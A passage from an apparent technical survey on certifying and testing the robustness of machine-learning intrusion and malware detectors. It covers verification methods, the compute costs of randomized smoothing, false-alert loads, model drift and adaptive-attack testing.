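At the smaller radius, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet 23 times smaller. BRONet's training data also included generated images, which LipNeXt did not use, so more data might widen LipNeXt's lead. Clean accuracy is still much lower than that of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which have exceeded 80% for years.

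Multiplying the scores doesn't improve the certificate, because the margin and L grow by the same factor. But the value of L during training affects what the network learns, with lower values favouring robustness over accuracy. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) chooses L automatically. After each pass, it compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on held-out data, and lowers L if the network is overconfident or raises it if it is underconfident. Runs that started from four different values of L settled on the same one. This could mean the operator doesn't have to search for L, though the value that gives well-calibrated confidence may not give the radius the operator needs.

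The target radius for the operator's box is again 0.187. The calculation of L can omit the columns of the first weight matrix for the 11 features that stay fixed in that threat model, which leaves 14 columns.

### Tree ensembles

Because a tree ensemble's score changes only at the trees' thresholds, a verifier can settle robustness exactly by examining a finite number of boxes, each with a constant score. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, use a verifier called VoTE, which works as follows:

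1. Start with the box of all permitted changes, with a separate budget for each feature if necessary.
2. Bound the ensemble's output over the whole box.
3. If every possible output has the correct label, the box passes. If none does, it fails.
4. Otherwise, split the box and repeat.

For example, suppose an attacker can move one feature between 0.37 and 0.47, and a positive total score means "malicious". Two trees split on this feature at 0.40. The first adds 0.5 to the score above the threshold and −0.2 below it, and the second adds −0.1 above it and 0.4 below it. Adding each tree's lowest value gives a lower bound of −0.3, which is too low to certify the flow. Splitting the range at 0.40 gives totals of 0.4 above and 0.2 below, which are both positive, so the flow is robust.

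Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used VoTE to find regions where small changes fool a detector, and built a filter called Iceman that flags inputs in or near those regions. The search took between 33 and 155 minutes on a laptop processor for ensembles of 25 to 50 trees. It runs before deployment and needs repeating only when the model changes. The search allowed changes of between 0.0001 and 0.005 of each feature's range, at least ten times smaller than the operator's budget of 0.05. A 500-tree ensemble with the operator's budget would probably take much longer.

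Iceman classified at least 98% of altered and unaltered inputs correctly on four datasets, but it doesn't provide certificates. An attack can still succeed if it stays outside the flagged regions. The filter's thresholds also came from extensive tuning on each dataset.

A defender can also make the trees more robust during training. GROOT chooses each split assuming that an attacker can move nearby training examples across the threshold. The resulting forest runs as fast as an ordinary one. In the same tests, its accuracy on the four datasets was 100%, 85%, 88% and 74%, with a false-positive rate of 89% on the last. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani also found that adversarial training could make tree ensembles easier to evade. Operators who adversarially retrain XGBoost should therefore verify a sample of flows before and after retraining.

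### Detectors that added content can't fool

All the certificates so far limit the size of a change. A malware author can add megabytes of harmless code, so *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* defines robustness by the kind of change instead. Let f be the detector's score, φ the feature extraction and τ the alert threshold. The detector is robust if

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

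whenever the attacker's permitted edits can turn program P into P′, however many edits that takes.

This is guaranteed if the attacker's edits never lower any feature and the score never falls when a feature rises. A classifier with the second property is monotonic. A neural network is monotonic if it has no negative weights and its activation functions are increasing, and XGBoost offers monotonic constraints as a training option. A monotonic detector needs no extra computation when it classifies a file.

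The choice of features matters as much as the classifier. The number of imported functions suits this method if an attacker can only add imports. A histogram of byte frequencies doesn't, because adding other bytes lowers a given byte's share. Substitutions cause a similar problem. If an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one, the first call's count falls, but the sum of the two counts stays the same. The same paper's ERDALT framework learns combinations like this sum from examples of attacks, though its protection is only empirical when the examples don't cover every substitution.

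Earlier monotonic detectors lost about 13% of their detection rate, because harmless features could no longer count as evidence that a file was safe. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes narrower properties as an alternative. A PDF file has a tree structure, and one property covers any insertions that leave at least one main branch untouched. These properties apply only to malicious files, so training doesn't have to enforce them on harmless ones.

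In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) largely removed the loss in a detector for Android malware. Many detectors add up evidence from an app's features. If one malicious feature contributes 3 and each harmless feature −1, adding four harmless features brings the total to −1. Their detector, MalSets, takes the maximum instead, which stays at 3 however many harmless features the attacker adds. It converts each feature's name into a vector with a text encoder, processes each vector separately, takes the maximum of each coordinate across the vectors and passes the result to a monotonic classifier.

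The text encoder also lets MalSets use features that didn't exist at training time. In the paper's dataset of 224,965 apps, 85% of the distinct features in the test period never appeared in the training year. None of five families of attacks evaded MalSets, and it had the highest F1 score under attack of all the detectors tested. The guarantee covers only added features, so it doesn't apply when an attacker removes or disguises malicious ones.

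Monotonicity is harder to apply to flows. An attacker can add packets, padding and delays, which raise totals such as bytes and duration but can lower averages. In the exploit flow described earlier, adding one 40-byte packet raises the total from 844 to 884 bytes and lowers the mean packet size from 84 to 80. The operator would have to drop averages and rates, or leave them out of the guarantee. An attacker may also be able to split one attack into several smaller flows, which lowers the totals for each flow. Large harmless downloads could cause many false alarms, because more bytes could never make a flow look safer.

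### Properties proved for intrusion detectors

A global property, such as monotonicity, holds for every possible input, not only near the inputs a defender has checked. Defenders can write other global properties based on what they know about attacks. In an approach that Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani attribute to Chen and colleagues (2021), a verifier searches for inputs that violate a property, the classifier is trained on them, and the process repeats until no violation remains. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani object that this scales poorly, since even one 32-bit feature has about a billion possible values between 0 and 1.

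Flood, Casadio and colleagues proved global properties of neural networks that classify flows from the sizes, timing, directions and flags of their first packets (*Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, 2025). They used Marabou, which encodes questions about a neural network as systems of constraints (*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024). One property requires the neural network to label a flow harmless if it has a standard TCP handshake, a normal web request, plausible packet sizes and gaps, and enough time since the last flow between the same machines. Another requires an alert when the handshake is normal but the gaps between packets are unusually long.

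None of the properties held for Flood and colleagues' first test network, a port-scan detector, until they trained it on violations found with PGD. Verifying all the global properties took about 8 minutes for a network with 44,000 parameters, but the time grew quickly with network size. One property took 41 seconds on that network and 5.5 hours on one with 2.8 million parameters. Conditions joined by "or" also increase the number of checks. Allowing either direction for each of ten packets would require 1,024 checks, so they kept only the common patterns and reduced the number to 16.

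The properties also improved detection on new data. A network trained on denial-of-service attacks from CIC-IDS-2017 had an F1 score of 0.56 on CIC-IDS-2018, and training with the properties raised it to 0.91. PGD training with a budget of 0.1 gave a network that was verifiably robust around each input, but its F1 score was 0.58. The improvement therefore came from expert knowledge about the attacks, which training on small changes to known flows doesn't provide.

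The proofs cover only flows that meet the stated conditions. The verified attack properties covered 83% of malicious test flows for denial-of-service attacks and 57% for password guessing over SSH. The conditions can also be wrong. One property labels every flow without a standard handshake malicious, and it defines a standard handshake as one whose first packet is exactly 52 bytes. Linux machines commonly send a first packet of 60 bytes, so the proof would guarantee false alarms on that traffic. Some properties needed more than 40 rounds of correction before they held.

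Failed proofs are also useful, because each one produces an input that violates the property. Flood and colleagues searched for evasive versions of database attacks in which the attacker could only delay packets, pad them or switch on flags. Delays worked best, padding needed much larger changes, and flags alone never worked. The search took about 12 hours per flow on a laptop, which is practical for a few representative attacks.

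### Which detectors these methods fit

The operator's small network suits these methods best because it has only 25 inputs and two hidden layers, and interval bounds can cover the required box directly. A sensible plan is to train with an IBP or hybrid loss, certify most flows with IBP, and try CROWN on the rest. Branch-and-bound can then measure how many of the remaining flows in a test sample are really vulnerable. For an existing XGBoost detector, a tree verifier can do the same without retraining.

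Interval-based certificates are a poor fit for raw-byte malware detectors. Overwriting one byte can replace its embedding with any of 255 others, so the interval has to include all of them. If the attacker can choose where to edit, every position needs such an interval, and an inserted byte also shifts everything after it. A monotonic detector that uses extracted features, such as MalSets, is a better choice when the main threat is added content.

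The operator's language model is an even worse fit. Interval bounds would widen through dozens of layers, and a Lipschitz limit is hard to obtain because, as Hu and colleagues note, there is no simple way to control it in attention layers. Their billion-parameter network shows that size alone isn't the obstacle, but it doesn't use attention. Even a tight bound on embeddings, like PGD on embeddings, wouldn't cover changes to the numbers in the text. For this model, applying smoothing to the flow features before they become text remains the practical way to get a certificate.

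## Running a certified intrusion detector on live traffic

The operator of a defended detector has to train the model, classify every flow that arrives and, for a certified defence, compute certified radii. Training happens before deployment and again when the traffic changes, while classification has to keep pace with the network. The operator can compute the radii later, or only for selected flows, because a radius describes how robust a decision is without changing it.

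Only randomized smoothing makes classification much slower, because the detector has to classify many noisy copies of each flow and take a vote. With the other defences, a detector classifies a flow about as fast as an undefended one.

### Why every flow needs a vote

Running the base classifier once on each flow and holding a vote only when it raises an alert would save computation, but it would let an attacker avoid the certificate. The certificate covers only the vote, and an evading flow never reaches the vote because the base classifier labels it harmless and raises no alert.

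Skipping the vote for flows that the base classifier already flags saves almost no computation. If 0.74% of the traffic is malicious and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, more than 99% of flows still need a vote. Skipping it is safe, though, because the system then raises an alert if either the single pass or the vote finds an attack.

A filter in front of the vote can work if its own decisions are certified. Suppose the operator's small network clears a flow only if every flow within the budget of 0.05 is provably labelled harmless too, and all other flows go on to the vote. If an attacker produced a cleared flow by altering an attack within that budget, the small network would also have missed the original attack, so the alteration gained the attacker nothing. The drawback is that attacks the small network misses in their original form never reach the more compute-intensive model.

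The detector doesn't need many votes to classify a flow when no radius is required. A few votes pick a candidate class, and if the next ten all agree with it, they show at α = 0.001 that this class has a majority. The operator can compute radii overnight for a random sample of flows, or for flows that an analyst is investigating.

### Measured certification times

Wang and colleagues timed their BARS method and several alternatives on one RTX 3090 graphics card (GPU). The smoothing methods used 10,000 noisy copies per input. The table gives the total time in seconds for harmless traffic.

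| Method | Kitsune, 1,000 packets | CADE, 10,000 flows | ACID, 10,000 flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | 13.2 | 5.3 | 29.7 |
| BARS, linear version | 13.8 | 5.8 | 29.9 |
| BARS, general version | 20.2 | 10.9 | 34.8 |
| CROWN-IBP, 100 radii | 194 | 59 | – |
| α-CROWN, 100 radii | 14,122 | 5,792 | – |
| β-CROWN, 100 radii | 10,055 | 1,480 | – |

Fitting the noise to each feature therefore adds little to the time a vote takes. The general version's times depend on the approximate Gaussian function described earlier, and with the exact function, the ACID flows took 26 minutes instead of 35 seconds.

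Each time listed for the CROWN methods covers 100 runs at different radii, which makes them look much slower than they are. Wang and colleagues used these runs to find the largest radius for each input, which smoothing gives in one run. An operator who only wants to know whether a flow withstands one fixed budget needs a single CROWN run. At a hundredth of the listed time, CROWN-IBP takes 1.9 seconds for Kitsune and 0.6 seconds for CADE, several times less than smoothing. An operator who needs the largest radius could find it to the same precision in about seven runs by halving the remaining range after each one. That would take about 14 seconds for Kitsune and 4 for CADE, roughly the same as BARS.

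α-CROWN and β-CROWN remain slower than smoothing at a single radius. None of the three CROWN methods works on ACID, whose activation functions use the sine function, because no suitable linear bounds were available for it. Where a CROWN method does work, its certificate covers the original detector, so live classification takes one pass and certification can run separately.

### From 116 flows a second to a national network

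The operator's 10 million flows a day average 116 per second. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 votes per flow would take the small network 39 minutes of arithmetic a day. ACID's measured time of 3 milliseconds per flow gives a more cautious estimate because it includes the overhead of a real system. At that speed, the votes would keep one GPU busy about a third of the time.

The language model needs far more hardware. Li reports that certifying one model on one dataset took one to two hours on a single GPU. For CIC-IDS-2018, that meant certifying 160 flows at three noise levels, or 480 certificates. This is reasonably close to the earlier estimate of about 4 seconds per certificate, which assumed efficient hardware use. At 7.5 to 15 seconds each, the operator would need between 870 and 1,740 GPUs to certify every flow.

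CESNET3, a busier network, connects public and research institutions in the Czech Republic and serves about half a million users a day. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2026) reports 190.3 billion flows in 995 days, an average of about 2,200 per second. This count excludes simple scans and traffic that only passed through the network, so a detector that had to examine everything would face a higher rate.

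The next table gives the number of GPUs needed for the average load on both networks. Each language model certificate used 20 copies to choose the class and 200 to certify it, and the table assumes time is proportional to the number of copies. The measurements come from different GPUs.

| Detector and vote | Time per flow | Operator, 116 flows/s | CESNET3, 2,200 flows/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADE, 10,000 votes | 0.6 ms | 0.07 | 1.3 |
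| ACID, 10,000 votes | 3 ms | 0.35 | 6.6 |
| Language model, one pass, no smoothing | 34–68 ms | 4–8 | 75–150 |
| Language model, 20 copies | 0.7–1.4 s | 80–160 | 1,500–3,000 |
| Language model, 220 copies | 7.5–15 s | 870–1,740 | 17,000–33,000 |

Even without smoothing, the language model needs several GPUs to keep up with the operator's traffic, and a short vote multiplies that number by 20. With the certified filter described above, the number of GPUs depends on how many flows the small network can't clear. If that were 2% of flows, full certificates from the language model would take 17 to 35 GPUs.

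Detectors that classify packets instead of flows face a much higher load. CESNET3 carried an average of 71 packets per flow, or 158,000 packets a second. Smoothing Kitsune with 10,000 votes takes 14 milliseconds per packet, so keeping up with CESNET3's traffic would take about 2,200 GPUs.

Averages also understate what the hardware must handle. The server in *Traffic Refinery* (2020) monitored a 10-gigabit link for a consortium of universities and recorded spikes of more than 100,000 new flows. The spikes coincided with dropped packets, so collecting the flows can fail before classification does. At ACID's speed, one GPU would take five minutes to classify 100,000 flows. An attacker could also create such a spike to delay the votes.

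According to *Where to Sample* (2024), established online detectors handle between megabits and tens of gigabits per second, far less than the terabits on some backbone and data-centre links. The system it proposes computes features from all the traffic and only then samples what to classify. This preserves information about packets whose flows are not sampled, but a certificate doesn't cover flows that the detector never classifies. If the detector classifies one flow in ten, a single-flow attack has a 90% chance of passing unclassified.

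Delay matters less than throughput for a detector that only raises alerts. CESNET3's monitoring software closes a flow record after 65 seconds without packets, or after five minutes if packets keep arriving. A vote that takes a few more seconds adds little to that wait. The extra seconds would matter for a system that blocks attacks as they happen, but such a system can't wait for complete flow records either.

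### False alerts

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in Zaro's tests, the operator would still get up to 10,000 false alerts a day. Checking 10,000 alerts at five minutes each would take 833 hours, a full working day for more than 100 analysts.

The share of alerts that are false depends on how common attacks are. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (Chakravorty and Elsayed, 2026) tested tree-based detectors on traffic between smart-device services, where 2.8% of the test records were attacks. The detectors caught 97% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 3.8%, yet about 57% of their alerts were false. Their F1 score of 0.97 did not reflect this because it was weighted by class size.

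With the operator's figures, 88% of alerts are real if the detector catches all 74,000 malicious flows. This share is higher mainly because one port scan and one flood produced 72,000 of those flows in the earlier example. Once an analyst has grouped them, the 2,000 flows from other attacks sit among 10,000 false alerts, so only about one in six of the remaining alerts is real.

Adding noise or hardening the model can raise the false-positive rate further, which the operator has to count as a drawback of the defence. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alerts or skim them by severity. This creates blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit. A detector that is harder to evade may therefore protect the network less well if it produces more alerts than the team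 can read.

### Undecided flows

Smoothing adds abstentions to this load. Li's Llama model abstained on 8% of the CIC-IDS-2018 flows. At that rate, the operator would have 800,000 undecided flows a day. The true number could be very different, because three-quarters of Li's test flows were attacks. On live traffic, the load depends mainly on how often the model abstains on harmless flows, and Li's test contained only 40 harmless flows.

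Raising the number of votes from 200 to 1,000 reduced abstention only a little in most of Li's tests. Abstention fell from 9.4% to 8.8% for Llama on CIC-IDS-2018 and from 23.1% to 17.5% for Qwen. The largest relative fall was from 9.2% to 4.2%, for Llama on HIKARI-2021. For many of the flows on which the detector still abstains, the votes are probably so evenly split that no practical number of them would settle the result.

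The simplest policies for undecided flows are to raise an alert for every one or to let them all pass. Raising an alert preserves the certificate. If the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to label an altered attack malicious, the sampled vote returns "harmless" with a probability of at most α, and any other result raises an alert. But this policy would add 800,000 alerts a day, more than any team could check.

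Letting undecided flows pass weakens the certificate near the edge of its radius, where the theorem guarantees only that more than half of all possible noisy copies would be labelled malicious. If the true share is 51%, a sample of 200 will almost always leave the detector undecided, and the altered attack gets through.

The operator can restore the protection by requiring a larger radius when evaluating the detector:

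1. With 200 votes and α = 0.001, the detector needs at least 123 votes for "malicious" to return that answer.
2. To get 123 votes with a probability above 99.9%, the true share for the altered flow must be about 72%.
3. With σ = 0.25, the share stays above 72% up to a distance of 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.72) ≈ 0.15 inside the edge of the radius.
4. Protection against changes of 0.187 therefore requires a certified radius of about 0.33.

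The operator needs a smaller margin if the detector always gives the answer with more votes, even when the vote is close. A true share of 61% is then enough for the detector to be right 99.9% of the time, and the required radius is about 0.26. Li's Llama model had a certified accuracy of 69% at a radius of 0.187 and at least 60% at 0.30, so this margin would reduce certified accuracy by at most 9 points.

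| Treatment of an undecided flow | Extra daily load | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | 800,000 alerts | Certificate holds up to its full radius |
| Let it pass | None | Needs a radius of about 0.33 to cover 0.187 |
| Follow the larger share of votes | Alerts for some of the flows | Needs a radius of about 0.26 to cover 0.187 |
| Take 1,000 more votes with the language model | 320–630 GPUs | Fewer undecided flows, which still need another rule |
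| Send it to a second detector | 800,000 classifications | Depends on how robust the second detector is |
| Alert on machines with unusually many undecided flows | One alert per machine | No certificate for a single flow |

When the detector abstains, the best default is probably to follow the larger share of the votes and raise an alert for any machine that produces many close votes. An attacker who repeatedly alters flows so that they fall near the decision boundary would then leave a pattern, even if some of the flows pass. Sending abstentions to a second detector makes sense only if that detector is also robust, because an attacker can reach it by forcing an abstention.

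### How quickly detectors age

Drift makes an old model less accurate as services, software and attacks change. Soukup, Plny and colleagues measured this effect in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025), using a year of encrypted traffic from an internet provider's backbone. They trained an XGBoost model on one week of flows to identify more than a hundred services. Its average F1 score over the year was 0.55 without retraining and 0.86 with 33 retrainings.

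Their method compares each day's distribution of every feature with the training data, giving more weight to the features that the model relies on most. When the weighted difference passes a threshold, the method replaces the oldest training flows with new ones and retrains the model. One retraining sometimes kept the model accurate for months, but in other periods it took several in a row because the traffic was still changing. The largest drop in accuracy came in March, after a change in the monitoring equipment, so a detector can suddenly become less accurate even on a stable network.

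Soukup and colleagues write that current traffic classifiers lose significant precision within a week or two. Koumar and colleagues found that a model that forecasts traffic volumes degraded more slowly. After about 2.3 months without retraining, its error was more than 1.5 times that of a model retrained every 30 days. Neither study tested intrusion detection, where attackers also change their methods deliberately. Chakravorty and Elsayed's models were more than 99.5% accurate on a random split of an older intrusion dataset, but only 77% to 80% accurate on its official test set, which includes attack types absent from training. *SEROA* (2026) also notes that random splits can greatly overestimate accuracy on later traffic.

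Each retraining repeats the cost of adversarial training. The table applies the earlier estimates to the operator's language model, assuming either five retrainings a year, as the forecasting study suggests, or 33, as in the service study.

| Training method | Accelerator-days per retraining | Five a year | 33 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.9 | 35 | 230 |
| Single-step adversarial training | 11.6 | 58 | 380 |
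| Noise training, one clean and two noisy copies | 21 | 100 | 680 |
| Ten-step PGD | 53 | 265 | 1,750 |

At 33 retrainings a year, PGD would occupy nearly five accelerators full-time. A single accelerator would take 53 days to retrain one model, which is too slow because the old model loses precision within a week or two. Retraining an existing model on a million recent flows instead of 10 million would cut every compute figure by a factor of ten, but the operator would have to check that the model is still robust to older attacks.

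For the small network, even 33 adversarial runs a year would take less than two days of computing with large batches. Labelling is the bottleneck, because the network would be retrained every 11 days, while the earlier estimate for checking a single day's grouped attacks was about a month of an analyst's time.

Malware detectors face the same problem, which Lucas and colleagues cite as a reason to make training faster. Monthly retraining against all three of their realistic attacks would take about 2,100 CPU-days a year, compared with about 130 for GreedyBlock training. They estimate that each test of a model's robustness takes another 1 to 35 CPU-days.

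Soukup and colleagues argue against retraining on a fixed schedule, although it is simple. Many of the retrainings would be unnecessary, and frequent retraining can make a model depend on features that soon change again. A fixed schedule also doesn't account for recurring patterns such as weekends. Koumar and colleagues found that the annual cycle was stronger than the weekly one for 97% of institutions on their academic network. An operator with a similar network could spread the 10 million training flows over a year, at about 27,000 a day, so that the model doesn't flag normal traffic during the summer break or Christmas as an attack. Recent flows would still need extra weight.

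### What happens to old certificates

A certificate applies only to the model it was computed for. Once the operator changes the weights, the earlier certificates don't cover the new model, which may be less robust on the same flows. Recertifying 10,000 test flows takes about half a minute at ACID's speed and 21 to 42 GPU-hours with the language model.

Retraining can also change what the radius means. If the operator rescales the features to fit the new data, one very large flow can double the range of the byte count. A radius of 0.05 then covers twice as many bytes, so comparing the old and new certified accuracies would be misleading. Keeping the scaling fixed avoids this, as long as the operator clips values outside the old range.

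If the operator doesn't retrain, the certificates stay mathematically valid, but certified accuracy falls as the traffic drifts and the detector makes more mistakes. Drift also undermines methods such as *RRISE*, whose guarantee assumes that new flows resemble the calibration data.

### Whether operators use these defences

The evidence on running certified detectors on live traffic is mostly indirect. Learned traffic classifiers can run on live links. *FastFlow* (2025) describes one that identified applications on a university's border link for a week, using a server with two 10-gigabit interfaces. Training it on about a million flows from the previous week took six hours on one GPU. If ten-step PGD multiplied that time by the usual factor of 7.7, training would take nearly two days, still short enough for weekly updates.

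The certification studies on network traffic are further from deployment. Wang and colleagues used recorded datasets and simulated how an operator might respond to small radii. Li says that needing 200 passes per query rules out using the language models in real time, and suggests certifying flows offline instead.

Cost may not be the only obstacle. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites two studies of machine learning practitioners. The title of one, from 2021, begins "I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems". The title of the other, a 2023 study of why industry doesn't adopt defences against adversarial examples, begins "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". Intrusion detection teams work in security, so they may be more aware of the threat, but they may still lack the machine learning skills or the labelled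 data that either defence needs.

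## Testing a hardened or certified detector

Both hardened and certified detectors need testing. A detector's accuracy against the best possible attacker is at most its robust accuracy in an attack test and at least its certified accuracy.

### How the two bounds fit together

Li tested the smoothed Qwen model on CIC-IDS-2018 with flows altered to fool a separate XGBoost model, using an L∞ budget of 0.05. Li reports 91.4% empirical robustness and 67.5% certified accuracy. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers only flows that the model classified correctly before the attack, while the second covers all flows. The certificate also uses an L2 radius of 0.05, which is too small to cover every change the attacker's L∞ budget allows.

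Both problems disappear if the results describe the same 1,000 flows and the same box:

1. Without an attack, the smoothed model classifies about 790 flows correctly.
2. Of these, 91.4%, or about 722, withstand the attack.
3. About 550 are correct and have a certified radius of at least 0.187, which covers the box.

The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 55% and about 72%. For the 172 flows in between, the attack found no evasion, but the certificate did not guarantee that none exists. The upper figure is approximate because Li measured clean accuracy and attack success in separate runs with different numbers of votes.

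Li compares 91.4% with 59.4% at a budget of 0.15. An L2 radius of 0.56 is needed to cover the box of changes that budget allows, but 200 votes at this noise level can't certify a radius above 0.46. The lower bound is therefore zero, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 72%.

The denominator matters just as much for attack success rates. This attack fooled the model on 8.6% of the flows it had classified correctly, but the model misclassified about 28% of all flows under attack. The smaller figure leaves out malicious flows that the detector missed before the attack, which makes an inaccurate detector look better. Li warns about both the denominators and the norms, but a reader who sees only the table could easily miss this. Publishing the four counts (all flows, correct before the attack, correct after it, and certified) avoids the problem.

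### Attacking a hardened detector

A robustness figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a cycle in which researchers defend against known attacks and others then find an attack that the defence doesn't cover. For example, adversarial training against single-step attacks led to multi-step attacks.

A good test therefore uses adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. For an intrusion detector, the procedure could be:

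1. Fix the model, the alert threshold and the perturbation set. Measure clean accuracy and the false-positive rate at that threshold.
2. Attack the whole system. If it takes a vote over noisy copies, average the gradients over many copies. If a second detector checks the flows that the first lets through, search for changes that get past both. For tree ensembles, search directly instead of following gradients.
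3. Run several types of attack, and count a flow as robust only if it survives all of them.
4. Add steps and random restarts until the success rate stops rising. Then try a very large budget, at which nearly every attack should succeed. If many still fail, the attack itself probably has a fault.
5. Repeat the test with changes that a real attacker can make, using a tool such as PANTS.
6. Report clean accuracy and false alarms beside robustness. A detector that raises an alert on every flow would withstand any evasion attack.

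Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, shows that testing with one type of attack isn't enough, because the model that does better against one attack can do worse against another. Adversarially trained models let through 5% of the flows that PGD had altered, while ensembles of ordinary models let through 98%. Against a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that evades detection, the adversarially trained models let through 39% and the ensembles 9%.

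Lucas and colleagues found the same pattern in malware detectors. A detector trained on instruction-replacement attacks missed only 7% of those attacks but up to 94% of attacks that appended bytes.

The best GreedyBlock model's 83% robustness is an upper bound if an attacker can choose a method for each file. The figure comes from only the most successful attack setting, in which appended bytes fooled the model on 17% of files. Displacement succeeded on up to 16% and replacement on 10%. If the three methods fooled entirely different files, only 57% of files would survive all of them. The overlap is probably large, but counting the files that survived every attack would give the model's actual robustness to this attacker.

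### Signs of a weak test

Several intrusion detection papers from 2026 rely on attacks that fall short of this procedure, and their own results often reveal the weakness.

Ten PGD steps should lower accuracy at least as much as one step with the same budget. But one of the two hardened networks tested by Nasir and colleagues had an accuracy of 33.2% under PGD and 31.5% under the single-step attack. The other hardened network showed the same reversal, while the undefended one didn't. The likely cause is the small PGD step size mentioned earlier. Since both attacks had the same budget, 31.5% is the better upper bound on the first network's robust accuracy.

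A larger budget shouldn't make an attack less successful, because it allows every change that a smaller one does. In Li's transfer test, success on CIC-IDS-2018 stayed at 8.6% when the budget tripled, and on HIKARI-2021 it fell from 1.6% to zero. The fall may involve only a few flows, but the attack clearly wasn't using the extra budget. Li presents the test as a consistency check, not as proof that the certificates are sound.

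Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested a defence that combines seven classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct harmless traffic and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. They used a single-step attack that followed the gradients of a separate neural network, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce flows that another mistakes for harmless traffic. Neither attack targeted the complete defence. On the NSL-KDD dataset, the defence had an F1 score of 84.2% on unaltered traffic and 89.2% under the single-step attack. A successful attack would lower the score, so either the attack's changes to the traffic had little effect or the two tests used different mixtures of flows.

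The same study shows why tests should measure false alarms as well as robustness. On unaltered UNSW-NB15 traffic, the defence detected 99.97% of attacks, but its recall averaged over the two classes was only 73.95%. It therefore recognised only about 48% of normal flows as normal, which is consistent with the published precision and F1 score. Soltani and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, but these figures imply one of about 52%, which would give the operator about 5 million false alerts a day.

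Alatawi's best defence, an adversarially trained ensemble, reduced average attack success to 3%. The paper reports the starting rate as 41% in one place and 56% in another. All the altered flows came from attacks on a separate neural network, and the same eight attack methods produced both the training and the test examples.

A second classifier in that study correctly identified the method used to alter a flow 97% of the time, so the methods seem to leave recognisable patterns. The ensemble learned altered flows as a separate class, and it may have learned these patterns instead of becoming robust. An attacker who uses another method, or attacks the ensemble directly, might not leave these patterns. Alatawi limits the claim to transferred attacks.

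Transferred attacks are still worth running because they simulate an outsider who has no access to the detector, but they can't replace attacks on the detector itself.

### What testing costs

Testing a detector can take more computation than training it. Lucas and colleagues describe earlier work on malware detectors in which testers attacked 39 saved versions of the models, using 100 malicious files and every attack variant, and repeated each attack five times. Testing took an average of about 17 days of computation per detector, compared with 11 days to train the best GreedyBlock model.

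Nearly all of this time goes on attacks that keep the program working. Instruction replacement takes an average of 908 seconds per file and displacement takes 487, while appending bytes takes about 5. Running all seven attack settings once on 100 files therefore takes about 2.8 days of computation, of which the appended-byte attacks take 25 minutes. At that rate, testing all 375 GreedyBlock models would take about 1,030 days of computation.

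The operator's small network is much easier to test. Attacking 1,000 flows with 1,000 PGD steps and ten restarts takes about half a second of arithmetic, so computing time is not a reason to stop at ten steps.

Testing the language model takes longer. An attack that tries 1,000 altered versions of each of 1,000 flows needs a million forward passes, or about 5.6 hours at the speed assumed earlier. If the system classifies each input by a vote over 200 noisy copies, each altered version needs 200 passes and the test takes 46 days. Using 20 copies during the search and checking only the successful evasions with the full vote would cut this to about five days.

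### Predicting which models are robust

Lucas and colleagues speed up testing with robustness proxies, which are quick measurements that help predict how a model will do against slow attacks. Some measure properties of the model's gradients, such as their average size and how smoothly they vary between neighbouring bytes. Others measure how soon the prediction changes when the tester masks the most important bytes. The rest are the success of the appended-byte attack, the detection rate on unaltered malware and the alert threshold.

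The method works as follows:

1. Run all the attacks on some of the models and compute the proxies for every model.
2. Select proxies one at a time, for as long as each addition improves the prediction.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts robustness from the selected proxies.
4. Rank the remaining models by predicted robustness and attack only the top 10%.

Lucas and colleagues tried three versions. The first fitted the regression on models from a subset of the training settings. The second discarded models that caught less than 80% of unaltered malware, then fitted the regression on a random fifth of the rest. The third also used the predictions to stop training weak models early.

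| Search method | Correlation between predicted and measured robustness | Models attacked | Training passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack every model | – | 375 | 375 |
| Subset of training settings | 0.92 | 110 | 375 |
| Random fifth of accurate models | 0.91 | 69 | 375 |
| Stop weak models early | 0.86, 0.64 and 0.06 after one, two and three passes | 50 | 219 |

All three versions found a model with 83% robustness, as good as the best of the 375. Attacking 69 models instead of 375 would cut the computation from 1,030 days to about 190, plus about a week to run the appended-byte attack on every model.

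The correlations above 0.90 come from pools that contain both very weak and very strong models. In the last version, the 12 models that reached the third pass were all fairly robust, and the correlation among them was only 0.06. The proxies can therefore help eliminate poor models, but choosing among the best still requires testing them with real attacks.

The correlation is also high partly because robustness is measured by the most successful attack, and the appended-byte attack is both a candidate for that attack and one of the proxies. The appended-byte attack was the most successful one against the best GreedyBlock model, so the quick test had already measured that model's robustness. When the regression predicted the success of displacement attacks alone, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.79. The predictions apply only to the types of attack used to fit the regression.

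### Checking a certificate

A certificate needs no attack to support it, but someone has to check that it covers the right changes. The norm is the easiest place to go wrong. Cullen and colleagues give a general conversion: over d features, a certificate with radius r in the Lp norm covers changes in the Lq norm up to

r × min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1).

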